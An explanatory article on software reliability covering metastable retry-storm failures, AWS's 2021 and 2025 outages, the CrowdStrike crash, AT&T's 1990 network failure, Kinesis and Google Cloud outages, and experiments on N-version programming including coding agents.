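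Load shedding means rejecting some requests, ideally before the server has spent much effort on them. This breaks the loop if it brings the load below the safe limit, but operators often don't know where the limit is. Suppose the site with 280 queries per second turns away a quarter of its customers. It could normally handle the remaining 210 queries per second, but one retry each raises the load to 420, and the outage continues. The operators have to turn away nearly half their customers before recovery is certain. Huang and colleagues blame uncertainty about the limit for long recoveries and for drastic steps such as rebooting servers.

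Rejected clients may also retry, so shedding can strengthen the loop it is meant to stop. The USENIX slides advise servers not to reject requests known to set off retry storms. They also describe clients that reject some of their own requests so the server doesn't have to. Brooker doubts that many companies can keep the most important work and drop the rest, because the parts of a large system depend on one another in complicated ways and managers may dislike the ranking of customers this requires.

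Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose handling original requests before retries. In their model, a server that does this recovers from the surge, and customers avoid the long waits that come with backoff. The server can handle all 30 new requests in each step and still has capacity for five from the backlog. This works only if the server can tell retries from original requests and has enough capacity for all the originals.

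Restarting the servers clears the queue and everything in memory, which ended the failure at Twitter. Brooker thinks metastability is an important reason why turning systems off and on again works so well. But a restart doesn't reduce demand. If 280 customers per second and all their pending retries reach the database when it comes back, the loop can start again within seconds. Operators therefore often block most of the load at first and restore it gradually.

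A restart can also be a trigger. In 2017, operators of Apache Cassandra, a database system, were restarting servers one at a time for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on the changes it had missed while new changes kept arriving. This added work for the other servers, which were already handling the load of the one that had been offline. The overload grew until the operators turned off a feature so that servers could rejoin.

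Adding machines raises the safe load without turning anyone away. However, the site with 280 queries and one retry would need a capacity of more than 560 to be certain of recovery, over twice what it needs on a normal day. Its operators would also have to get the new machines running during the outage.

### Finding the danger in advance

In a 2021 paper, Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. Trial and error is a poor way to solve it, because a single load test of a real service can take a day or more and there are far too many combinations of settings to try.

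*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Amazon employees, proposes a series of increasingly realistic tests. The first is a mathematical model that runs in seconds. Settings that look dangerous go to a simulation, which takes minutes, and then to an emulator, a dummy service that runs on real cloud machines but waits instead of doing any work. Only the most worrying cases reach a stress test of the real service.

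In one simulation, a server can handle ten requests per second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 per second for ten minutes and then returns to five. If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the system is still failing half an hour later, but if it can hold only 35, the system recovers. The timeout explains much of the difference. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, so its client gives up long before the answer comes. At the back of a queue of 35, the wait is three and a half seconds, so the answer can still be used. A longer queue lets the server reject fewer requests, but it can fill up with requests whose clients have already given up.

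The emulator also got stuck with the longer queue, but after the surge, the share of its requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher than in the simulation. The researchers had not yet found out why. They had simulated at most three services that depend on one another, and they wrote that each prediction has little practical value for a service's operators until a test on the real system confirms it.

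*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) develops the mathematics behind the first step using a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state records how many requests are at the server and how many failed requests are waiting to retry. The model gives the most likely direction of change from every state. When both numbers are small, the system tends towards an empty queue, but beyond a certain point it tends towards a full queue with many retries.

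In the paper's main example, a server that can handle ten requests per second normally receives 9.5, and each request times out after nine seconds and can be retried up to three times. The load rises to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5. Without retries, a backlog of 100 requests would take about 200 seconds to clear, since the server can handle half a request per second more than it receives. With retries, the queue was still full after 600 seconds. The queue length beyond which the server doesn't recover isn't sharply defined, and the paper puts it at about 100 requests in one passage and about 65 in another.

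The example also shows that the simple formula for the safe load can be far too cautious. The formula guarantees recovery only below 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5 requests per second, but the simulated system recovered quickly after the researchers reduced the load to eight. The formula assumes that every attempt fails, while in a real overload some answers still arrive in time. An operator who could calculate the necessary cut for a particular system might therefore turn away a sixth of the customers instead of three quarters.

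Alvaro and colleagues also define a system as metastable if it soon settles into one of several groups of states but takes far longer to move from one group to another. By this definition, the failed state need not last forever, since a lucky run of quick answers could end it, but the wait may be much longer than any business can accept. The definition helps explain why textbooks on queues rarely mention metastability. The standard model of a single queue without retries has no second state to get stuck in, because the backlog either tends to shrink or tends to grow.

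The analysis covers only retry storms in systems where clients send requests to servers, so it would not have found Twitter's garbage-collection loop. The basic model's recovery times can be quite wrong until the researchers adjust it to match simulations, and they still rely on simulation to check its predictions. Even so, they say the method lets them find and reproduce failures within hours instead of weeks, and that models of three servers or fewer are enough for many of the problems they have seen at a large cloud company.

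*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model to show why the loop is essential. A server handles three requests per round and has a queue with room for ten. When more than four requests are waiting, the excess time out and their clients send copies, up to three per round. A burst of eight requests causes a few copies and then clears. After a burst of ten, the queue falls to seven and stays there, because in every round the server handles three requests and three copies replace them, even if no customer sends a new request.

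The paper proves that, in models of this kind, a metastable state requires a feedback loop. Without one, each output depends only on a limited number of recent inputs, so the effect of any burst eventually disappears. But a loop alone isn't enough. An ordinary queue has one, because the number of people waiting now depends on how many were waiting a moment ago, yet it empties when people stop arriving. The model also allows failures other than steady overload. In one example, a single large burst makes the system produce a spike of output every second round for ever. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say they have seen such oscillations in their own data centres.

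Their 2026 paper moves from prediction to proof, and traces metastable failures to parts that each work properly alone but disrupt one another when they try to recover. For example, a client retries to get its answer, which adds to the server's queue. The server works through that queue in order, so other clients' answers arrive late. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this arrangement a metastable fault. Whether it leads to a failure depends on the order in which the system does its work. They therefore recommend postponing actions that could disturb other parts until the whole system has settled, and carrying them out cautiously even then.

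To prove that a design will recover, the researchers imagine an adversary that can do specified things, such as crash servers or send surges of requests, and show that the system returns to normal after any shock the adversary could cause. The proof covers every fault that such shocks could set off, so the designer doesn't have to find them all in advance. The researchers applied the method to the software that manages a group of servers at a large gaming company, where the number of active servers had swung up and down in an earlier incident. They designed a replacement and proved that it would recover, and they argue that the proof did not depend on knowing what had gone wrong in the original.

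The guarantee covers only what the adversary is allowed to do. If the adversary can crash servers but not slow them down, the proof does not cover slow servers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect new adversaries to reveal new weaknesses, as happens in computer security, and they call their method a modest first step towards software that companies could use in production.

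## What went wrong in the AWS outages of 2021 and 2025?

In each outage, rare conditions exposed an old defect in AWS's own automation, and the reactions of other programs slowed recovery. On 7 December 2021, a surge of connections congested the network behind AWS's control systems for almost seven hours. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of one program updated the same DNS record in the wrong order and left it empty. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but most other services did not recover until the next afternoon. Both outages began in Northern Virginia, in the group of data centres that AWS calls US-EAST-1.

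### Three programs with one job

The record that became empty belonged to DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses in many of its other services. Clients connect to DynamoDB through a name, or endpoint. DNS translates that name into the address of one of many load balancers, which spread requests across servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the service maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. Software updates them continually to add capacity and avoid broken hardware.

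Two kinds of program do this work. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, which lists the load balancers for each endpoint and the share of traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do this same job in separate parts of the region, so updates can continue if one part fails.

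Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the system in more detail in a talk in December 2025. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published by Kazuya, is a machine-made transcript of the talk. Howard said it was harmless for two Enactors to make the same update, since the second repeats the first. But the engineers found simultaneous changes hard to reason about, so they added a lock that lets only one Enactor at a time change an endpoint. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB. The Enactors have to work even when DynamoDB is down, so their lock is a small text record in Route 53 that names the current holder. An Enactor that finds an endpoint locked tries again later.

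An Enactor applies a plan by building a complete new set of records and then pointing the endpoint at it. Older sets stay in place for a while, so an operator can return to one with a single change. Because every plan adds records, a clean-up process deletes sets much older than the latest plan.

### How the record became empty

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It usually finishes so quickly that this check still holds when it reaches the last endpoint. Just before the outage, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row. Howard called this very unusual, because the engineers expected the three Enactors to fail about equally often. The Enactor waited before retrying after each failure and fell further behind. If its waits had started at one second and doubled each time, ten failures in a row would have delayed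 it by 17 minutes. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing new plans.

The table shows what happened next. Howard made up the plan numbers 110, 145 and 146 for illustration, but AWS describes the same order of events.

| Step | What happens | Plan in force at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. | 109 |
| 2 | The slow Enactor keeps failing to get a lock. The Planner produces plans 111 to 145. | 109, then newer plans |
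| 3 | A fast Enactor applies plan 145 and starts its clean-up. | 145 |
| 4 | The slow Enactor gets the lock and applies plan 110, relying on its check from step 1. | 110 |
| 5 | The fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110, because it is much older than plan 145. | None |
| 6 | An Enactor tries to apply plan 146, but the update fails because the previous plan is missing. | None |

The lock could not prevent this because it controls only who may write, not whether the plan is still current. The slow Enactor held the lock in step 4, as the rules required. A second check immediately before writing would have caught the mistake if no other Enactor could have changed the endpoint between the check and the write.

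The designers had considered that an Enactor might apply a slightly old plan, and this did not worry them because the next new plan would soon replace it. They had not expected an Enactor to apply a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. The failure also required the slow Enactor to write plan 110 after step 3 and before the clean-up. If it had written before step 3, plan 145 would have replaced plan 110. If it had written after the clean-up, plan 110 would already have been gone, and in one published model of the race an Enactor abandons a plan that has been deleted.

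The number of plans also mattered, because the clean-up judges a plan's age by how many newer plans have been produced. Howard said most plans came from routine changes, such as added capacity, that did not need to happen quickly. In his view, the defect would have stayed hidden if the Planner had produced fewer plans.

Step 6 turned a brief error into a long one. Each time an Enactor applies a plan, it also updates a rollback record, which points to the previous plan so that operators can restore it. Route 53 accepts either both changes or neither. With plan 110 gone, the software tried to point the rollback record at nothing, and Route 53 rejected the whole update. Howard thought the outage would otherwise have been large but short, because the next plan would have filled the empty record.

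The incident combined both kinds of failure that identical components can suffer. Emptying the record was a coordination failure, because it took two Enactors working at different speeds. A shared defect then kept the Enactors from refilling it. An Enactor running alone would also have got stuck on the missing plan, and having three did not help because they all ran the same code.

### Why testing had not found the race

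AWS calls the defect a latent race condition. Howard said a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers it. Even if the test failed once, an engineer might blame a brief fault, rerun the test and see it pass.

A model checker is better suited to this problem. It takes a simplified description of a program and works through every possible order of steps, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) builds such a description from AWS's account, with one Planner and two Enactors. The rule is that no Enactor may delete the plan in force. The checker found a violation in which the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts cleaning up, the slower one applies plan 3, and the faster one then deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps indivisible, so that the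 other Enactor could not act between them.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (muratbuffalo, 2025) translates this model into TLA+, another language for describing concurrent programs. The first translation treated everything an Enactor does as one uninterrupted action, and no race appeared. The race appeared only after muratbuffalo split the action into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both models rest on guesses about AWS's internal design. They confirm that the published sequence of events is possible, but they can't show how likely it was.

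The DynamoDB team had models of other parts of the service but none of this one. After the outage they built one and found that the original design did not contain the race. Small changes to the software over the years had introduced it. As Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out, a model made at design time would not have caught the defect. The team would have had to keep updating the model as the code changed. They used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the model with the code. It found the differences that had led to the race, but it also flagged some that were deliberate simplifications in the model, so the engineers still had to judge which mattered.

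### From one empty record to a day of failures

From 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region received an answer with no addresses. These programs, including the many AWS services that store their own data in DynamoDB, could not open new connections to it.

By 12:38 AM, engineers had traced the trouble to the DNS records. Howard said his team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly at the cause, but finding it among the others took 15 minutes. The plans were labeled with long random identifiers instead of numbers, and tired people found these identifiers hard to tell apart. Many of the repair tools also relied on the Enactor, the program that was stuck. The engineers got some internal tools working again, then restored the records by hand at 2:25 AM. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because their computers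 had stored the empty DNS answer.

By then other parts of AWS had problems of their own, which the restored record did not solve.

| Part of AWS | What went wrong | What engineers did | When it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's DNS record | Empty from 11:48 PM | Restored the records by hand | 2:25 AM |
| Leases on physical servers | Renewal collapsed after 2:25 AM | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines from 4:14 AM | 5:28 AM |
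| Network settings for new virtual machines | Backlog from 5:28 AM | Reduced the load | 10:36 AM |
| Load balancers | Misleading health checks from 5:30 AM | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 AM | Soon after 9:36 AM |
| Launches of virtual machines | Temporary limits still in force | Relaxed the limits from 11:23 AM | 1:50 PM |

EC2, the service that rents virtual machines to customers, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to keep a lease on each physical server. DWFM has to confirm each lease every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines already running on those servers were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones there. Customers who tried to launch a machine got an insufficient-capacity error, even though the servers were working.

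The leases had lapsed over more than two and a half hours, but DWFM tried to restore them all at once when DynamoDB recovered. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

AWS calls this state congestive collapse. It fits the pattern of a metastable failure because it continued after DynamoDB recovered. The engineers had no established procedure for it and worked carefully to avoid making things worse. After trying several other fixes, they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the DWFM machines, which emptied the queues. The collapse lasted just over three hours, longer than the DynamoDB failure that caused it.

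Recovering the leases created the next backlog. A system called Network Manager sends each new virtual machine the settings it needs to communicate. It had to process the changes that had built up during the night as well as new ones. By 6:21 AM it was running late, so customers could launch virtual machines, but those machines had no working network connection.

### Health checks that removed healthy machines

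AWS's Network Load Balancer service uses health checks to find broken machines and stop sending them traffic. During the outage, the checking system began using new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The next check sometimes succeeded, so the system repeatedly removed machines from DNS and put them back.

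These changes increased the load on the checking system, which delayed further checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover designed for the loss of a whole group of data centres. The failover moved traffic away from working machines, and connections failed if a customer's remaining machines could not carry the extra load. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

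The false results also affected AWS Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused automatic systems to shut down some of Lambda's machines. This would normally do little harm because replacements start quickly, but EC2 still could not launch them reliably. Lambda ran short of capacity, and engineers had to postpone less urgent work to prioritize requests that someone was waiting on.

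Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, reacted similarly. When the credentials on some of its machines expired, its software tried to replace the machines. The replacements could not start, so the affected databases became unavailable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

The support website moved to another region as designed. Its programmers had also designed it to bypass a system holding account information if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid information instead, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

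### The congestion of December 2021

The 2021 outage started with an overload. AWS has a main network, which carries customers' applications and most of its services, and an internal network for basic functions such as monitoring, internal DNS and parts of EC2's control plane. Network devices connect the two. According to AWS (2021), an automatic process began adding capacity to a service on the main network at 7:30 AM on 7 December. This unexpectedly caused many clients on the internal network to open so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices between the networks.

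Messages then arrived late or not at all, and programs on both sides responded with more connection attempts and retries. The clients had backoff, which AWS described as well tested and intended for this kind of congestion. But an issue that had not appeared in the code's many years of use prevented the clients from backing off adequately. AWS did not describe the issue further, and its account does not suggest that it was a race condition.

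Huang and colleagues classify the outage as a metastable failure kept going by retries. They had to use their judgement, because public incident reports often leave out details. AWS describes the feedback loop that such a failure requires and the persistent congestion, but not how long the original surge lasted, so it is hard to say how much of the seven hours came from the loop alone.

The congestion also cut operators off from their live monitoring data, which travelled over the internal network. They turned to logs, which first clearly showed a rise in internal DNS errors. Because they also believed DNS traffic was adding to the congestion, they moved it to other paths. By 9:28 AM the DNS errors had stopped and some services had improved, but the congestion remained, and its source was still hard to find without monitoring data.

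The operators then moved the heaviest traffic to separate devices, switched off some services that used the network heavily and added capacity. This went slowly, partly because the tools for deploying changes also ran on the internal network, and partly because the operators were being careful. A hasty change could have broken the many customer applications still running normally on the main network. Congestion eased considerably by 1:34 PM, and the devices had fully recovered by 2:22 PM.

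Some repairs also caused delays. At 12:35 PM, operators tried to reduce the load on the devices by pausing message delivery in EventBridge, a service that passes notifications between programs. They resumed delivery two hours later, but messages arrived late until 6:40 PM because of the backlog.

### Safeguards that took part in the failures

Backoff, the wait between retries, contributed to both outages. In 2021, clients waited too little and kept the network congested. In 2025, an Enactor backed off as its programmers had intended, but its plan became dangerously old during the waits. A program's information can go out of date while it waits, so the program needs to check that information again before it acts.

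Surfing Complexity lists five features of the DNS system that were meant to improve reliability but together made the 2025 failure possible: redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Each was a reasonable answer to a foreseeable problem, such as a broken machine or a bad plan, but the designers did not anticipate the combination that caused the failure.

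A system with only one Enactor would have avoided this race, because there would have been no second Enactor to delete its plan. If the only Enactor had stopped, the DNS records would have stayed as they were, which is tolerable for a while. Engineers switched off the Planner and Enactors in every region by 5:38 AM on 20 October, because the same race could have happened anywhere, and AWS ran without them for days. However, AWS also uses the Enactors to move traffic away quickly when part of a region fails, and a lone Enactor might be in the part that failed.

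There was little sign of either defect during years of normal service. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84 per cent over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95 per cent over five years. The remaining 0.16 per cent of a year is about 14 hours, roughly the length of the October 2025 outage, so the previous months would have shown a customer almost no sign of the risk.

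### Recovery as a separate problem

Repairing the original fault took up less than a fifth of the 2025 outage. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, attributes the outage's length to recovery steps that had to happen in sequence. EC2 could not restore its leases until DynamoDB was working, and new machines could not start and receive their network settings until the leases were restored. ThousandEyes argues that rushing these steps would probably have caused new failures. The collapse of the lease system supports this, since it began when a large backlog of work arrived at once.

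Operators had too little information in 2021, and in 2025 the one useful alarm was lost among hundreds. In both years, some of the tools they needed and some automatic repairs depended on the system that had failed. In 2021, many servers in API Gateway, which passes customers' requests to the right programs, needed replacing, but the replacement process had to wait for EC2 to recover. Redshift's replacement process had to wait for EC2 in 2025 too. Automatic replacement works well when one machine breaks, but during a large outage many services may need new machines when none are available.

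After the 2021 outage, AWS disabled the scaling process that had triggered it and began fixing the backoff defect, a job it expected to finish within two weeks. It also changed the network's configuration to protect the devices from another such surge. This last change may matter most, because it does not require every client to behave correctly.

By 22 October 2025 the team had fixed the race condition and checked the fix, and by 28 October the automation was running again in all regions. AWS also promised three changes to the systems that had failed later in the night. The first limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The second limits how much work EC2's network systems accept, based on the length of their queues. The third adds tests of how DWFM recovers to the existing tests of how it handles large loads.

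Howard described a longer project to divide DynamoDB into cells, separate copies of the service that each serve some of the customers. Each cell would have its own endpoint and DNS management, so a bad DNS plan would affect one cell instead of a whole region. The cells would still need a shared list of their names, and customers have to update their software before AWS can complete the change. Howard also warned that more complex systems tend to fail more often, so dividing a service into cells may replace a few large outages with more small ones.

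## How can one defect disable every copy at once?

One defect disables a whole fleet if every machine has it and encounters its trigger at about the same time. Machines that run the same program have the same defects. Whether they also encounter the trigger together depends largely on how their operators distribute software, data and work. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file to its customers' Windows computers, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million of them crashed.

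### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Attack methods change quickly, so the company often sends the sensors files with new patterns to look for. These files contain data, not program code, so CrowdStrike can send them without releasing a new version of the sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company released a sensor that could detect misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs that a pattern could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

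The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read that input. On 19 July, one new pattern required a particular value in that position. The sensor's list held only 20 memory addresses, one for each input, so it read the next entry in memory as the 21st. The code checked that this entry wasn't blank, but not that the list was long enough. The entry was not a valid address, and using it crashed the computer.

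When an ordinary program makes such a mistake, Windows can usually close the program and keep running. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block what other programs do. A memory fault there stops the whole machine. The sensor also loads early in the start-up process, so that it can catch malicious software that also loads early. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted.

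CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all the automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st position, as did the first patterns that customers received. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each new file before release. It compared the 19 July file with the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and approved it. Running the new pattern in a real sensor would have exposed the fault, but the company ran such tests only when it introduced a feature, not for each later pattern.

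CrowdStrike also released the file to the whole fleet without trying it on a small group of customers first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been offline, but machines that crashed too early to download anything could not get the corrected file. Technicians had to start many computers in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand, which required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. About 99 per cent of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

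The crashing machines did not interact. Each one received the same file from CrowdStrike and would have crashed even if no other machine had received it. This was a common-mode failure. The wider disruption came through the organisations that depended on the machines. For example, airlines cancelled flights, stranding passengers whose own computers worked normally.

### A telephone network that crashed its neighbours

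In January 1990, failures caused by a shared defect spread from machine to machine in AT&T's long-distance network in the United States. The network routed calls through 114 large computers called switches, and the company had loaded the same software update into all of them in mid-December. AT&T (1990) reported that a switch in New York developed a minor hardware problem at about 2:30 PM on 15 January. Following its usual routine, the switch signalled neighbouring switches to stop sending new calls, spent four to six seconds recovering and then resumed service.

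The update had changed how neighbouring switches detected that a switch was working again. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the change in an interview reprinted in Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*. Before the update, a recovered switch sent a separate message to signal that it was back. Under the new software, it began sending calls without that message, and its neighbours treated the first call as the signal.

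This was quicker, but it left each neighbour vulnerable for several seconds while it updated its records. If two calls arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged data in the processor handling them, and the processor shut down to restart. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same program, so another closely spaced pair of calls could stop it too. In the student paper *All Circuits are Busy Now*, Burke (1995) traces the flaw to one misplaced instruction, which made the program skip a step and overwrite data it still needed.

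When the neighbour recovered and started to send calls, it could disable its own neighbours in the same way. The trouble therefore lasted nine hours, although the first fault had lasted seconds and there were fewer calls than on a normal Monday. Engineers stabilised the network by suspending traffic on backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the processors. They restored the previous program the next day.

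The outage was both a common-mode failure and a coordination failure. Every switch had the same defect, which AT&T could later reproduce in a laboratory, but messages from recovering switches exposed it in the live network. Testing one switch would have found the defect only if the test had imitated the timing of messages from a neighbour that had just recovered.

### A limit that every server reached together

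Amazon Kinesis, an AWS service for handling streams of data, failed on 25 November 2020 because its fleet had grown too large for the limit on threads set on each server. A thread is a strand of work that the operating system runs alongside others. Kinesis had many thousands of front-end servers, which passed customers' requests to the right machines behind them. To keep its information current, each front-end server communicated with every other one and used a separate thread for each, so every server needed more threads as the fleet grew.

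Suppose the limit is 5,000 threads and each server needs 200 for other work. A fleet of 4,801 servers just fits, because each server uses one thread for each of the 4,800 others. One more server puts all 4,802 over the limit. Engineers normally add servers to reduce the load on each one, but in this design every new server also added a thread to each existing one.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) says that engineers finished adding a fairly small number of servers at 3:47 AM. Existing servers took up to an hour to detect the new ones, and the first alarms came at 5:15 AM. Servers over the limit could not finish building the map they used to route requests. They produced so many kinds of error that the engineers needed more than four hours to find the cause. The engineers had mainly suspected a memory shortage, and acting on that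 theory would have meant restarting the fleet twice.

Removing the new servers brought the thread count back below the limit, but the remaining servers still had to be restarted. A restarting server builds its map with the same resources it uses to answer requests. If too many had restarted at once, they would have been slow, and the system might have marked them unhealthy and removed them. The engineers therefore brought back only a few hundred per hour, and Kinesis returned to normal at 10:23 PM, 17 hours after the first alarms. Testing a single server could not have revealed the thread limit problem, because a server running alone needs no threads for others.

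### A blank field in every region

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began as a common-mode failure. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database.

On 29 May Google began to release a version of Service Control with an extra quota check, one region at a time. Nothing failed, because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, such a change entered the database with some fields left blank by mistake. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted,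 read the same data and crashed again.

Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an emergency off switch, and within 40 minutes of the first crashes the code was disabled everywhere. Smaller regions then recovered, but in some larger ones the programs restarted together, a problem known as a thundering herd, and overloaded the database they all needed. Service Control had no backoff with random delays to spread out the restarts. Full recovery in the Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases.

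### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, engineers give a change to a few machines, watch for trouble, and then extend it to larger groups. CrowdStrike now releases its pattern files this way, pausing after each group to collect data. If it had sent the file of 19 July to one per cent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a short pause would have revealed the problem, because a sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe. The drawback is that the last group waits longer for protection against a new attack. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where to accept these updates.

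A staged release catches only defects that appear while it is under way. Google had staged its code but not the data that exposed the fault. It promised to copy worldwide data in steps and to put new code behind feature flags, which can turn a feature on for a few users at a time. According to its report, a flag would have revealed the problem before the change reached customers. AT&T's update had run for about a month without trouble, so a rollout over two or three weeks would have missed the flaw. A slower rollout might have left some switches on the old program on 15 January, which could have slowed the spread.

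Staging also requires that some machines remain unaffected by the change. The Kinesis engineers took an hour to add their servers, but each addition increased the number of threads on every server in the fleet, so they had no unaffected group to compare with or fall back on.

### Dividing a fleet into cells

Dividing a fleet into cells, as AWS plans to do with DynamoDB, can keep a defect from affecting all of it. After the Kinesis outage, AWS sped up work to divide the front-end servers, as it had already done with the machines behind them. In the earlier example, splitting the fleet into twelve cells of 400 servers would cut the communication threads each server needs from about 4,800 to 399. AWS also favors cells because they can stay at a size engineers have already tested. Engineers can build and test one full-sized cell, which is hardly practical for a fleet of many thousands of servers.

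Cells give little protection if something reaches all of them at once. Google's regions had separate programs and databases but shared the policy data. A failed cell can also overload the others if its work moves to them. Google Cloud (2026) reported that one of its zones in Britain lost power on 20 October 2026. Work moved automatically to the two neighbouring zones and used up their available processing capacity, so customers there had errors and delays too.

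The same power failure shows how a spare copy can be useless. The data centre had two controllers to start its emergency generators, one active and one on standby. A cable fault cut one of the two main supplies while workers had disconnected the other for repairs. Both controllers ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which measured voltage on the supply side of the disconnected breaker. The sensors detected power that was not reaching the building, so neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out.

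### Do separately written programs fail separately?

A second controller with different software might have started the generators, but not if it had relied on the same sensors in the same way. Using different programs for one job is called deliberate diversity. In its best-known form, N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer.

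The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail independently on a given input with a small probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail is about 3*p*². If each program fails 700 times in a million, at least two fail on the same input about 1.5 times in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully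 checked reference program.

The programs were individually good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced shared failures on only about 127 inputs. In one shared mistake, programmers testing whether three points lay on a straight line checked for an angle of zero at one of the points but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult. They had not copied from each other, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, 3,000 miles apart.

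Supporters of N-version programming objected. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs were a small classroom exercise without proper development standards or enough testing, and that a more disciplined process had produced few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which figures existed. They added that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' later study hadn't tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did so with 20 other programs, and also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

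Joseph, one of the former students, objected that the system gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions make similar errors, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. Their reply holds for an aircraft that must keep flying, but their original paper describes Swedish railway software in which two programs control the signals and any disagreement turns the lights red. Where stopping is safe, programs that fail at the same time are still useful if they fail differently.

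Diversity did help in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three programs failed about 40 times in a million, far more than independence predicts but much less than the average single program. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on independence for extreme reliability, not to diversity itself. American aviation rules call for critical systems that fail no more than about once in a billion hours of operation, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels.

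AI has made it much cheaper to write many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 48 passed the first 200 tests.

| Result on one million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | About 127 | About 115 |
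| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | About 40 | 131 |

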